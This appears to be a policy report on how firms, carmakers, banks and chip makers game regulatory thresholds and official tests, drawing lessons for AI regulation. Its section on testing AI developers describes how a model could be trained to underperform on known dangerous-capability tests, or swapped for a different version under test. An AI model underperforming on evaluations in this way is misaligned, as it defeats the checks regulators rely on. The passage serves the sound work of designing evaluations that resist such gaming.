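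Random errors in the rebuilt headcount would not explain how it differs from the declared one. Such errors could spread a real peak over the neighbouring sizes, and the two counts do often differ. They came within one employee of each other in only about half of the firms with 30 to 70 staff. But random errors should go both ways, and only under-declaration jumps near the threshold. The share of firms declaring exactly one employee too few jumps when the rebuilt headcount is 50, and the share declaring exactly two too few jumps at 51. The pattern continues, more faintly, in firms more than 20 employees above the threshold. In each case the error brings the declared number down to 49. Firms that declared too many employees show no such jumps.

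This is strong evidence that most of the peak was a reporting response. That response was puzzling, because a false tax return shouldn't have helped a firm avoid the works council and profit-sharing duties. Those duties legally depended on full-time equivalents, which count a half-time worker as half an employee, rather than on the number in the tax return.

In practice, declaring fewer than 50 employees did help firms avoid having a works council. About 25% of firms that declared just under 50 employees had one the following year, compared with about 60% of those that declared just over 50. The share did not jump at 50 full-time equivalents, the legal threshold, and more than half of the firms with around 70 full-time equivalents had filed no report of a works council election.

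Askenazy and colleagues attribute this to differences in who could see each number. The declared headcount was public, but employees and unions had no access to the contracts and hours needed to calculate the legal headcount. Tax officials had little reason to check the declared number, since it generally didn't affect the tax due. Thousands of pages of labour inspectorate reports contained no sign that inspectors checked firm size either. In a dispute over profit-sharing for 2005, which France's highest civil court decided in 2017, the works council's auditor had counted 50.31 workers for November 2004 and the employer's auditor 49.98.

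The rules seem to have had little effect on how fast firms near the threshold actually grew. In the social security records, firms that declared 49 employees grew about as much as firms that declared 50 or more. The true size of firms just below the threshold varied slightly less from year to year, which is a small sign of a real response.

Firms that declared 50 or more employees earned about €1,100 less profit per employee, or €55,000 for a firm of 50. Askenazy and colleagues attribute about €40,000 of this to works councils and profit-sharing, which move money from owners to workers without necessarily making the economy poorer. Their figure looks too high, because they put 0.2% of the wage bill at €29,000, but for 50 employees earning about €29,000 each it is €2,900. With that correction, the two duties account for about €30,000, still the largest part of the gap.

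The evidence that firms under-reported their size is more convincing than the evidence that the rules cost them little. Firms that under-reported had been growing faster than firms that didn't, so comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of avoiding the rules. Garicano and colleagues relied mainly on tax data but also ran checks using full-time equivalents from social security records. But if a cost estimate assumes that a peak caused by false declarations consists of firms that stopped growing, it will overstate the harm.

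### The Sarbanes-Oxley exemption

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after a series of accounting scandals. Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's internal controls, the procedures that keep its accounts accurate, and requires an outside auditor to attest to them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly delayed applying the section to companies with a public float below $75 million, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the auditor requirement. Public float is the market value of the shares not held by directors, managers or large shareholders. Companies measure it once a year, on the last business day of their second fiscal quarter.

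Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, measured the effects of compliance on small firms by comparing firms with a public float just above $75 million with those just below it, in a sample of 301. Some firms had manipulated their float in 2004, when the duty began, which would have biased a direct comparison, so Iliev used each firm's float in 2002, before the threshold mattered, to predict which side it would have been on. Compliance made reported earnings more conservative, but it also imposed costs, with audit fees roughly doubling in the first year, and reduced the market value of small firms.

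Managers could lower the float by reducing either the share price or the number of shares in outsiders' hands. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman looked for signs of both in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2008), a draft of an article published the following year. Their sample covered 6,946 firm-years, one for each firm in each year, from firms with a market value of $150 million or less. They compared exempt firms with firms already subject to the section, before the law (1999 to 2001) and after it (2003 to 2005). If the difference between the groups changed after the law, the exemption was a likely cause. The table gives the main results; "larger" means a float of at least $45 million.

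| Outcome | Estimated change after the law | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Float below $75 million a year later | 8.5 percentage points more likely | Exempt and covered firms |
| Investment | Down by 3.3% of total assets | Larger and smaller exempt firms |
| Any dividend or share buyback | 3.2 points more likely | Larger and smaller exempt firms |
| Number of shares held by outsiders | Down by about 4% | Larger and smaller exempt firms |
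| Share of bad news in company announcements, second quarter | Up by 29 points | Exempt and covered firms |
| Earnings higher than a year before, second quarter | 5.4 points less likely | Exempt and covered firms |

The drop in investment is the most serious result because some firms may have given up growth to avoid an audit requirement. The timing of bad news and low earnings looks more like an attempt to influence the measurement. Earnings rose unusually fast in the third quarter, after the test date. But the evidence on announcements comes from only 175 firm-quarters, and the earnings result is statistically weak. Gao and colleagues found no clear change in new share offerings after controlling for other differences between firms.

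Firms also had some discretion over whom to count as an insider. In a later study that Dharmapala summarises, Gao found that firms facing higher compliance costs classified more of their shares as held by insiders. This is a reporting response, since the same people owned the same shares.

Dharmapala's study applies the bunching method to the years 1993 to 2015. It found no bunching at $75 million before the law. From 2003 onwards, there were 151 more observations between $66 million and $75 million than the 1,121 the counterfactual predicted. The predicted number is about 125 per $1 million of float, so the marginal firm reduced its float by only about $1.2 million (151 ÷ 125).

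Almost all of the bunching occurred before 2010. It virtually disappeared after Congress made the exemption permanent, although a permanent exemption should be worth more to a firm than a temporary one. One possible reason is that compliance had become cheaper, since the auditors' regulator issued a new standard in 2007 that seemed intended to reduce the cost. Dharmapala treats the modest bunching as a reason to doubt that the rules were very burdensome, but notes that another explanation could be that firms find it expensive to manage their float.

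The small shift that Dharmapala measured is hard to reconcile with a drop in investment worth 3.3% of assets. Both could be true, because a firm with a float of $50 million that invests less to stay away from the threshold would not add to the number of firms just below $75 million. But the investment result depends on the strong assumption that larger and smaller exempt firms would otherwise have changed in the same way after 2003.

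### Rules that depend on several years

Under both laws, whether a firm has crossed the threshold depends on its size at more than one moment. In France in 2015, a firm had to set up a works council once it had reached 50 employees in any 12 months of the previous three years, so a brief rise to 50 didn't trigger the requirement.

The PACTE law of May 2019 made the French thresholds more lenient, and supporters justified it partly with the cost estimates of Garicano and colleagues. Profit-sharing and many other duties now apply only after a firm has had at least 50 employees for five consecutive calendar years, and a single year below 50 restarts the count. The works council rules kept a shorter period of 12 consecutive months. The data that Askenazy and colleagues used end in 2015, so their results do not measure the effect of this change.

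The five-year rule gives firms less reason to stay small, since they can grow past 50 employees without taking on new duties for years. But it gives a firm in its fifth year above the threshold a much stronger reason to drop below it once, because one year at 49 postpones the duties for at least another five years. If firms can do this by misreporting their headcount, the law may have replaced a small yearly incentive to misreport with a large one every few years.

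The American rule makes it easier to become subject to the duties than to escape them. A company became subject to them if its float was $75 million or more on a single test date. Until December 2005, it could leave only if its revenue and float were both below $25 million for two consecutive years. For the rest of the period Dharmapala studied, its float had to fall below $50 million. This discourages firms from crossing the threshold for the first time, but a firm that has crossed gains nothing by letting its float fall back to $74 million. That is why Gao and colleagues could use covered firms as a comparison group, and why Dharmapala left 1,508 firm-years out of the main analysis.

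A multi-year test could work for an AI developer's revenue, which changes every year, but it would make little sense for training compute, because a five-year wait would probably exempt a model for its whole commercial life.

### What carries over to AI

The bunching method does not carry over well to compute thresholds, because only a few dozen developers train models near one, while thousands of firms are near the French and American thresholds. Dharmapala's data contained 151 more observations than the expected 1,121, an excess of about 13%. If the observations were independent, the count would typically vary by only about 33 by chance. With 11 expected models, a 13% excess would be one or two models, which is less than the typical chance variation of about three. Developers could therefore respond as strongly as the American firms did, and the effect could still be undetectable in the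 data.

The incentive may also be weaker for large AI developers. Gao and colleagues cite an industry estimate that Section 404 cost multibillion-dollar companies about 0.5% of revenue but could cost small ones close to 3%. A duty with a large fixed cost takes up a larger share of a small firm's revenue, so a new developer with its first large model has more reason to avoid a compute threshold than a company with billions in revenue.

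The French study relied on a payroll record for every worker, but no equivalent record exists for training compute. Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used. Cloud bills, chip purchases and electricity use could provide a second measurement, but a company that owns its data centres holds most of these records itself. The records also don't show which model a chip was training.

A good second measurement helps only if someone uses it. The French state had the payroll records throughout the period that Askenazy and colleagues studied, but its labour inspectors did not use them to find firms that had under-reported. Regulators could make the same mistake with compute by accepting a developer's declared total without comparing it with the bills.

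## Official tests of cars and banks

In France, payroll records gave the state a second count of each firm's workers. European regulators had no such check when they first tied rules to car emissions and bank risk, and the firms supplied much of the measurement themselves. Carmakers prepared the cars for the official emissions test, and large banks built the models that estimated the risk of their own loans. AI developers are in a similar position when testing their own models for dangerous abilities.

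### Europe's laboratory test for fuel use and CO2

A carmaker needs official approval before it can sell a new model in the EU. As part of the approval, a driver takes the car through a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers in a laboratory while instruments measure the exhaust. The test gives the car's official CO2 value, in grams per kilometre. It also gives the official fuel consumption, since a litre of a given fuel releases a nearly constant amount of CO2.

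Until 2017, official European car tests followed a set driving pattern called the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). It lasted about 20 minutes at an average of 34 kilometres an hour, with the car standing still for about a quarter of the time. The carmaker chose which country's authority would approve the model and paid the company that tested it.

In 2009 the EU adopted a binding target of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre for the average new car, phased in from 2012 to 2015, with fines for carmakers that missed their share of it. Several governments also taxed cars by their official CO2 value. A lower laboratory result therefore saved money even if the car emitted no less on the road. Because the target applied to a carmaker's average, a lower result for any model helped, so cars would not bunch just below a single value.

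Researchers measure the effect by comparing the test with ordinary driving:

gap = (road CO2 − official CO2) ÷ official CO2.

A car with an official value of 120 grams that emits 150 on the road has a gap of 25%. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, tracks the gap using data from Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers record the fuel they buy. The gap was below 10% for cars built in 2001. It was 32.7% on the old test for cars built in 2018, according to ICCT (2024).

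The timing suggests that the policies caused much of the increase. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) measured road consumption using Dutch drivers' fuel-card data and found increases in gaming that it calls startling. An earlier draft places the sharp rise after what it describes as aggressive policy reforms. But the gap would have grown somewhat even without gaming. Systems that switch the engine off at a standstill save more fuel in a test where the car stands still so much than on a motorway, and drivers use air conditioning, which the old test left off.

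### Test tolerances and Volkswagen's software

The old test gave carmakers a lot of freedom. They could run it at any temperature from 20 to 30°C, which helped because a warmer engine has less friction. They could fully charge the battery beforehand, so that the engine did not have to charge it during the test. They could declare a CO2 value below the measured one, as long as the measured value was no more than 4% above the declared one. A car that measured just under 125 grams could therefore have an official value of 120. These are reporting responses, and they are also creative compliance because the rules permitted each step.

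Volkswagen installed illegal software in its diesel cars. The software detected the laboratory test from signals such as steering wheel position, ran the pollution controls fully during the test, and weakened them on the road. The pollutant was mainly nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, rather than CO2. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software and pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017. The scandal broke in 2015 after an analysis by ICCT, according to Clean Energy Wire (2024), a German news service on energy policy.

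Investigators found the software by driving the cars on roads with portable instruments. The laboratory results were excellent and could not have revealed it. Carmakers could produce a large CO2 gap with lawful tolerances alone, so banning the software did little to close the gap, and a regulator that looks only for cheating will miss most of the problem.

### Who gained from the gap

Reynaert and Sallee concluded that car buyers gained overall when carmakers gamed the test, even when buyers trusted the ratings and ended up paying for more fuel than they expected.

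The reason is the price of the car. Suppose, using invented figures, that better engineering would cut a model's official value by ten grams for €400 per car, while careful preparation for the test would achieve the same cut for €50. Competition pushes carmakers to pass on much of the €350 saving to buyers. A misleading label harms a buyer only if accurate information would have led them to choose a different car. If every carmaker exaggerates by a similar amount, the ranking of cars changes little and few buyers choose differently.

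In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations for the 2018 draft, the harm from mistaken choices was about a tenth of the price effect over a wide range of assumptions. They also estimated that an emissions policy roughly triples what one carmaker gains by gaming when all the others are honest, so a strict target increases the pressure on honest firms as well.

The result depends on how much of the saving carmakers pass on, and it covers only buyers. People harmed by climate change are worse off, because the official emissions reductions are larger than the real ones. AI customers might benefit in the same way as car buyers if a developer avoids expensive safeguards and charges less. Those customers are unlikely to complain to regulators, since the danger falls mostly on other people.

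### The new test and measurement on the road

In 2017 the EU began replacing the old cycle with the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which is longer and faster and allows carmakers fewer tolerances. ICCT compared the two tests directly for cars built in 2018 and found that the gap between official and on-road emissions was 32.7% under the old test and 7.7% under the new one. By 2022 the gap under the new test had grown to 14.1%. According to ICCT, official values fell by about 7.3% from 2018 to 2022, while on-road emissions fell by 2.3%.

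That is an increase of about 1.6 percentage points a year, roughly the average rate under the old test since 2001. Part of the increase may come from a low starting point. The EU planned to set later targets as percentage cuts from WLTP values around 2020, which gave carmakers a reason to declare high values in the first years and lower ones afterwards. That would also be a response to the rule, but it would mean the early 7.7% made the new test look better than it was. ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, with data up to 2024, still finds a gradual increase.

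Since 2021 the EU has also measured fuel use on the road. New cars carry a meter that records it, carmakers and national authorities report the readings, and the European Commission compares them with the official values, as the European Environment Agency explains. In the first results, road figures were more than 20% above official ones, according to CarAdvice's *Real-world emissions 20 per cent higher than test results claim*. In the Netherlands, the research institute TNO (2023) found a larger improvement from a worse starting point.

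| Cars | Official test | Road CO2 above official value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, built 2018 | NEDC | 32.7% | ICCT |
| Germany, built 2018 | WLTP | 7.7% | ICCT |
| Germany, built 2022 | WLTP | 14.1% | ICCT |
| Netherlands, before the change of test | NEDC | 50% | TNO |
| Netherlands, after the change of test | WLTP | About 15% | TNO |
| EU, first data from on-board meters | WLTP | More than 20% | CarAdvice |

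ICCT found that plug-in hybrids, which have an engine and a battery that drivers charge from the mains, emit about five times their official CO2 value on the road. Most of the difference probably arises because many drivers charge the car less often than the official value assumes. The carmaker still gets credit for the low value.

The carmakers' association ACEA responded to ICCT's findings in Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. It argued that the on-board data were too recent to show a trend, and that laboratory tests exist mainly so that customers can compare cars. The first objection was fair for the on-board data, which began in 2021, but ICCT also has a longer series from drivers' own records. The second is weaker, because TNO found that the new test predicts individual cars' road emissions less well than the old one did, even if it is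 closer on average.

### Capital rules based on banks' own models

A bank's capital is, roughly, the part of its funding that comes from shareholders and can absorb losses. Regulators require more capital for riskier loans. They used to sort loans into a few broad classes, so a bank needed the same capital for a loan to a shaky company as for a loan to a sound one. The Basel II international agreement, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let large banks estimate the risk of each loan with their own models, subject to a supervisor's approval.

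The most important estimate is the probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower fails to repay within a year. For a loan to a company, the required capital as a share of the loan is

LGD × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) + √R × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)) − PD] × M.

LGD is the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults, R measures how closely borrowers' fortunes move together, M adjusts for the length of the loan, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term in square brackets is the share of such loans that would default in a one-in-a-thousand bad year, minus the share that defaults on average. The bank supplies PD, and the agreement fixes everything else in the brackets.

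For a loan of €1 million with the standard LGD of 45% and a length of two and a half years, the formula gives these amounts:

| Bank's estimate of PD | Required capital |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | €55,700 |
| 1% | €73,900 |
| 1.5% | €84,500 |
| 2% | €91,900 |

A bank that estimates 1% when the true figure is 2% therefore saves about a fifth of the capital it should hold.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation*, examined whether German banks did this. Banks moved their loans to the new approach in stages, so for a time their own estimates determined the capital required for some loans but not others, often within the same bank. Behn and colleagues used data on individual loans to compare the two groups. The comparison helps to separate the effect of the rule from that of the 2008 financial crisis, which affected both groups.

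The default rates that banks estimated for regulation were too low. Actual rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the banks' models predicted, according to a 2016 draft by Behn and colleagues. If a bank predicted that 1% of its borrowers would default, between 1.5 and 2% did. Banks also charged higher interest on loans they made under the new approach, which suggests they knew those loans were riskier than the models predicted.

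Model error alone could make the estimates too low, especially in a crisis, but it would not explain why banks charged more for these loans. The published version adds that under-reporting was greater at banks that gained more from it. These findings are strong evidence that the banks adapted strategically, and they fit Daníelsson's warning about risk models that regulators rely on. The evidence is stronger than it is for cars, where researchers had to infer most of the gaming from a gap that other factors also affected.

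Large banks also gained at the expense of small ones, which mostly kept the older approach. Behn and colleagues conclude that simpler and more transparent rules would work better. Their evidence supports distrust of the banks' estimates more clearly than it supports simple rules. When every company loan needs the same capital, a bank can raise its returns by lending to the riskiest companies, without any false estimate. A later version of the Basel agreement combines the approaches by letting banks use their own models, but not to reduce their total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard method gives.

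### Why the Federal Reserve kept its models secret

The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, tests large banks with models of its own. Its yearly stress test estimates how much capital each bank would lose in a severe recession over nine quarters. The 2026 recession, for example, has unemployment peaking at 10% and house prices falling by about 30%, according to a release from the Federal Reserve (2026). Since 2020 the result has determined part of a bank's required capital, called the stress capital buffer:

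buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends.

The capital ratio is capital divided by risk-weighted assets. If a bank starts at 12%, falls to 9% in the test and plans dividends worth 0.5% of risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 3.5%. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets frees $4 billion of capital if it finds a way to lower the projected loss by 0.4 percentage points.

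Before each test, the Fed told banks what recession it would assume, but not exactly how its models would estimate the losses from it. Until 2018 it gave only a broad description of the models, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). From 2019 it published some equations and key variables, along with the models' results for hypothetical loan portfolios, but kept the rest secret.

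The Fed's secrecy about its models was meant to make its tests harder to game. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), Michael Barr, a Fed governor who opposed full disclosure, described how banks could use the details. They could buy more of the assets whose risk the models underestimate, make their accounts look safer on the test date, or take out temporary hedges (contracts that pay out when other investments lose money) that they could not keep in a real crisis. Barr also worried that banks would replace their own models with the Fed's and all miss the same risks.

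But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the Fed's models are accurate, as Kupiec points out in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, which argues that inaccurate models could lead banks to put resources in the wrong places. Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, analyse a subtler drawback of secrecy, that a bank may avoid socially useful investments because it fears failing the test.

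An invented example shows how this happens. A bank can make a loan that earns $4 million if the bank passes the test, but costs it $10 million if it fails and must raise capital. If p is the bank's estimate of the chance of failing, the loan is worthwhile when

4 × (1 − p) > 10 × p,

that is, when p is below about 29%. If the models are secret and the bank puts p at 40%, it refuses the loan, even when the loan would have passed. If the regulator publishes the models, the bank makes every loan that it knows will pass, including bad ones that the models wrongly treat as safe.

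Leitner and Williams show that a regulator can keep the models secret and solve the caution problem by making the test easier. In the example, an easier test might lower p to 20%, and the bank would lend. Some disclosure can still be better, such as when banks have a strong appetite for risk or when a shortage of capital does little damage. The best policy may lie between full secrecy and full disclosure. These results come from a theoretical model, so the Fed can't use them to measure how much gaming or caution its own test causes.

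### The Fed's decision to publish its models

Banks had complained about the Fed's stress test for years, and in 2024 the industry sued the Fed over it (Schroeder, *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon*, 2026). In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the equations, variables and coefficients of its models and to invite public comment every year on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. The Fed argued that disclosure would make it more accountable, bring in criticism that could improve the models, and help banks plan (Federal Reserve, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models*, 2025).

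In a memo to the board, Fed staff warned that disclosure could lead banks to rely on the same models (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*). It could also delay changes to the test while risks build up in areas that the test treats mildly. The proposal defined a material change as one that could move any bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average by at least 0.1. The Fed could therefore avoid the comment process by splitting a large change into smaller ones that each fall below its own threshold.

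Barr also argued that banks would complain about parts of the models that raise their requirements and stay quiet about parts that understate risk, so public comment would tend to push requirements down. The proposal came with new models for loan, market and operational losses, which would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. The Fed expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model would use the banks' own estimates of some income and expenses, and banks would have a reason to make those optimistic. He added that the Fed could not take back the models' details once it had published them.

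Barr's account of the incentives is persuasive, but nobody has measured how large the response will be. Barr himself complained that the Fed accepted that gaming would increase but did not try to quantify by how much.

In February 2026 the Fed kept the existing capital buffers until 2027 so that it could consider comments on the models before calculating new buffers. Barr dissented again. He called the frozen buffers outdated and treated them as an early sign that public comment would make the test stagnate (Barr 2026, *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*).

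The Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The rules are largely the same as the proposals, and the new models will apply to the 2027 test, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss, so a hedge against only one of them will help less.

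From 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's two most recent results. It expects this and the other changes to halve the year-to-year swings in requirements. A bank still benefits from looking good on one test date, because improving one result by a percentage point lowers its buffer by half a point for two years, instead of by a full point for one.

### Should AI developers know the exact test?

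The dispute over stress tests also applies to tests of dangerous capabilities, whether a government, an outside evaluator or the developer runs them. A developer that knows the exact test can run it during training and find a problem months before release. Outside researchers who can see the test can check whether its questions are good. A developer that doesn't know the test may be too cautious, as in Leitner and Williams's model. For example, it might remove harmless biology from its training data because it can't tell which knowledge would count against it.

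But a developer that knows the questions can train a model to do badly on them. Publishing the questions also makes them more likely to end up in later models' training data by accident, a problem that bank stress tests don't have.

Whether regulators should keep a test secret depends mainly on how much of the danger it covers. If developers can only get a low score by removing the dangerous ability, regulators should want them to prepare for the test, and secrecy gains little. If the test is a small sample of a large field, developers can change the score without changing the ability. A set of 200 questions about dangerous viruses is a small sample, as was the 20-minute drive on rollers used to test cars.

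An evaluator could measure the difference by writing two equally difficult sets of questions, publishing one and keeping the other secret. Suppose a model answers 20% of the published questions correctly and 70% of the secret ones. With 200 questions in each set, chance would typically produce a difference of about four or five points, so a 50-point difference would be strong evidence that the low score was specific to the published questions. This comparison would serve the same purpose for AI as the on-board meter does for cars.

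Leitner and Williams's results somewhat support keeping a test secret when missing a danger would be very harmful, since one of their conditions for disclosure is that shortfalls do little harm. For the same reason, making a secret test easier is a poor remedy for excessive caution when the test concerns biological weapons. Even if the test is secret, a developer that hosts the model can read the questions as they arrive, unless the evaluator gets private access. The developer can also submit a different version from the one it later sells, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in the laboratory than on the road.

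A compromise would be to announce the ability under test, the scoring method and some sample questions, and keep the rest secret. Developers would know what to look for and could challenge a result, but could not train on the answers. The Fed ran a version of this from 2019, publishing its scenarios and sample results but not its full models. For AI, someone outside the company would have to keep writing new questions, which is expensive when only a few experts can write them and some of the answers are dangerous.

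## US export thresholds for AI chips

Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China, and has defined those chips by published performance figures. Chip makers, above all Nvidia, adapted to these thresholds. Their responses are unusually easy to document because Nvidia sold the full version of each chip in other countries, which shows what it would have sold in China without the rule. Economists studying French firms had to estimate what would have happened without the rule those firms faced. Chinese AI developers then adapted their training methods to the weaker chips. Smugglers also evaded the controls by bringing some restricted chips into China.

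### The 2022 rule and the A800 and H800

The thresholds come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered a chip only if it met two conditions. It had to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) with other chips, leaving out memory chips, and it had to score at least 4,800 on this measure of processing:

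score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation.

Bits per operation is the length, in bits, of the numbers the chip works with. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 4,992, and the links that connect it to other A100s run at 600 GB/s. The thresholds were therefore equal to or just below the A100's figures. By default, BIS would deny most licence applications for chips that met both conditions.

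A chip maker could avoid the rule by making a chip that failed either condition, and Nvidia did so by slowing the links. It sold China the A800, an A100 with links cut to 400 GB/s, and the H800, a version of the newer H100 with links of 400 GB/s instead of 900. Nvidia did not reduce either chip's main processing speed for AI. The H800 scored about 15,800, more than three times the processing threshold of 4,800. Getting an H100 below that threshold would have meant cutting its speed by about 70%.

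The rule also covered chips that users could reprogram to reach 600 GB/s, so a software limit would not have been enough. Nvidia said in November 2022 that buyers could not program the A800 to exceed the limit.

### The 2023 rule and the H20

A year after its 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security had learned that some chips outside the rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore dropped the test of link speed (National Law Review, 2023). It kept the threshold of 4,800 for processing power, now called total processing performance, and required a licence for any chip that reached it, regardless of link speed. The A800 and H800 were both above the threshold.

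With only that limit, buyers could have replaced each powerful chip with several smaller ones. To prevent this, BIS added a second measure:

performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres.

If a maker divides an 800 mm² data-centre chip that scores 4,800 into three equal chips, each scores only 1,600 but still has a density of 6. The rule still covers the smaller chips because it applies to any data-centre chip that scores at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.

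BIS also created a lower tier. It covers chips that score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and chips that score at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. An exporter could sell lower-tier chips to China after notifying BIS, which had 25 days to object.

These limits did not cover one kind of large AI chip, which scores just under 2,400 and has a density below 3.2. A chip with that score needs an area of more than about 750 mm² to keep its density that low. Nvidia's H20 uses the H100's design, with an area of 814 mm², but performs only 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 2,368 and a density of 2.9.

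Nvidia cut the H800's link speed but kept its processing speed. For the H20, it cut the processing speed and restored the links to the full 900 GB/s. Each time, it cut the feature that the export rule in force at the time measured, which is strong evidence that the rule determined the design.

Nvidia also adapted a gaming graphics card to the export rules. The 2023 rule exempts chips that score below 4,800 if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres. The RTX 4090 scores about 5,285, and Nvidia made a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, that scores about 4,707.

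### Why the H20 was better at running models than training them

Total processing performance is a reasonable guide to how useful a chip is for training, but a poor guide to how well it runs a finished model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory and then calculate with them. The reading often takes longer than the calculation, and its speed depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can read from memory each second. Neither the 2022 rule nor the 2023 rule limited memory bandwidth, and Nvidia gave the H20 more of it than the H100 has (4,000 GB/s versus 3,350 GB/s).

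Take a model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes. Each token requires about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion. The chip reads the parameters once for all the requests it is handling, but does the arithmetic separately for each request. At the chips' rated speeds, the times for one token per request are:

| Step | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the parameters | 20.9 ms | 17.5 ms |
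| Arithmetic for 1 request | 0.07 ms | 0.47 ms |
| Arithmetic for 100 requests | 7.1 ms | 47 ms |

If the chip reads and calculates at the same time, the slower step determines its speed. With one request, the H20 is about 19% faster than the H100, although it has only 15% of the H100's processing speed. The two chips are equally fast at about 44 requests, and with 100 the H100 is more than twice as fast. The example leaves out the record of each conversation, which the chip must also read. This adds memory traffic, which favours the H20 when answers are long.

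In training, by contrast, the chip processes thousands of tokens together, so arithmetic takes most of the time. It would take almost seven H20s to match the processing speed of one H100, and about two to match one A100. A threshold on processing speed therefore restricted training much more than it restricted running models. This difference mattered more as developers built models that reason at length before they answer.

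Chinese companies at first showed little interest in Nvidia's export chips, but early in 2025 they reportedly ordered more H20s to run DeepSeek's models, according to heise online's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules* (2025). These orders fit the chip's strengths, but they are weak evidence on their own because many companies also expected the new administration to restrict the H20. That gave them the same reason to hurry as the firms in Lucas's example of a temporary tax credit. In 2022, BIS made a similar argument for acting quickly, saying that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers.

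### The H20 licence requirement and its reversal

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China. The requirement also applied to any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two, according to a securities filing by Nvidia (2025). The government said it was concerned that the chips could end up in a supercomputer. Fortune (2025) reported that the controls also covered AMD's MI308 chip.

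The new requirement used the H20 as the threshold and covered the features that Nvidia had been free to keep, so another cut in processing speed would not have helped Nvidia avoid it.

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in late April, but the change led it to take a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025). Its H20 sales fell by $4 billion the following quarter, according to Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat* (2025). A company that builds a product to fit a threshold in one market can lose much of its investment when the threshold changes.

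Fortune (2025) reported that the administration signalled in late July that it might allow H20 sales after all, as part of a trade truce with China. The chip's capabilities had not changed since April, so the reversal is little evidence of whether the threshold had been set at the right level.

### The 2026 rule on the H200

On 8 December 2025, President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra (2026). The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Nvidia sells the same chip in the United States, so this time the government changed the threshold to allow an existing chip.

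The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The processing limit is only slightly above the performance of an existing chip, the MI325X, which scores about 20,900. On 14 January, Trump imposed a 25% duty on imports of certain chips with similar but not identical performance figures, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

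The table shows how far each chip fell below the relevant threshold. The chip figures are taken or calculated from the makers' specifications. The 2022 rule counted a chip's transfer rate over all its connections, so the totals for the A800 and H800 include 64 and 128 GB/s, respectively, for the ordinary connection to the rest of the computer.

| Rule | Threshold | Chip | Chip's figure | Margin below the threshold |
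|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Transfer rate of 600 GB/s (with a score of 4,800) | A800 | 464 GB/s | 23% |
| October 2022 | Same | H800 | 528 GB/s | 12% |
| October 2023, lower tier | Score of 2,400, or density of 3.2 for scores from 1,600 | H20 | 2,368; density 2.9 | 1.3%; 9% |
| October 2023, chips not for data centres | Score of 4,800 | RTX 4090 D | 4,707 | 1.9% |
| April 2025 | The H20's memory bandwidth or link speed | H20 | Equal by definition | None |
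| January 2026 | Score of 21,000 and memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s | H200 | About 15,800; 4,800 GB/s | 25%; 26% |
| January 2026 | Same | MI325X | About 20,900; 6,000 GB/s | 0.4%; 8% |

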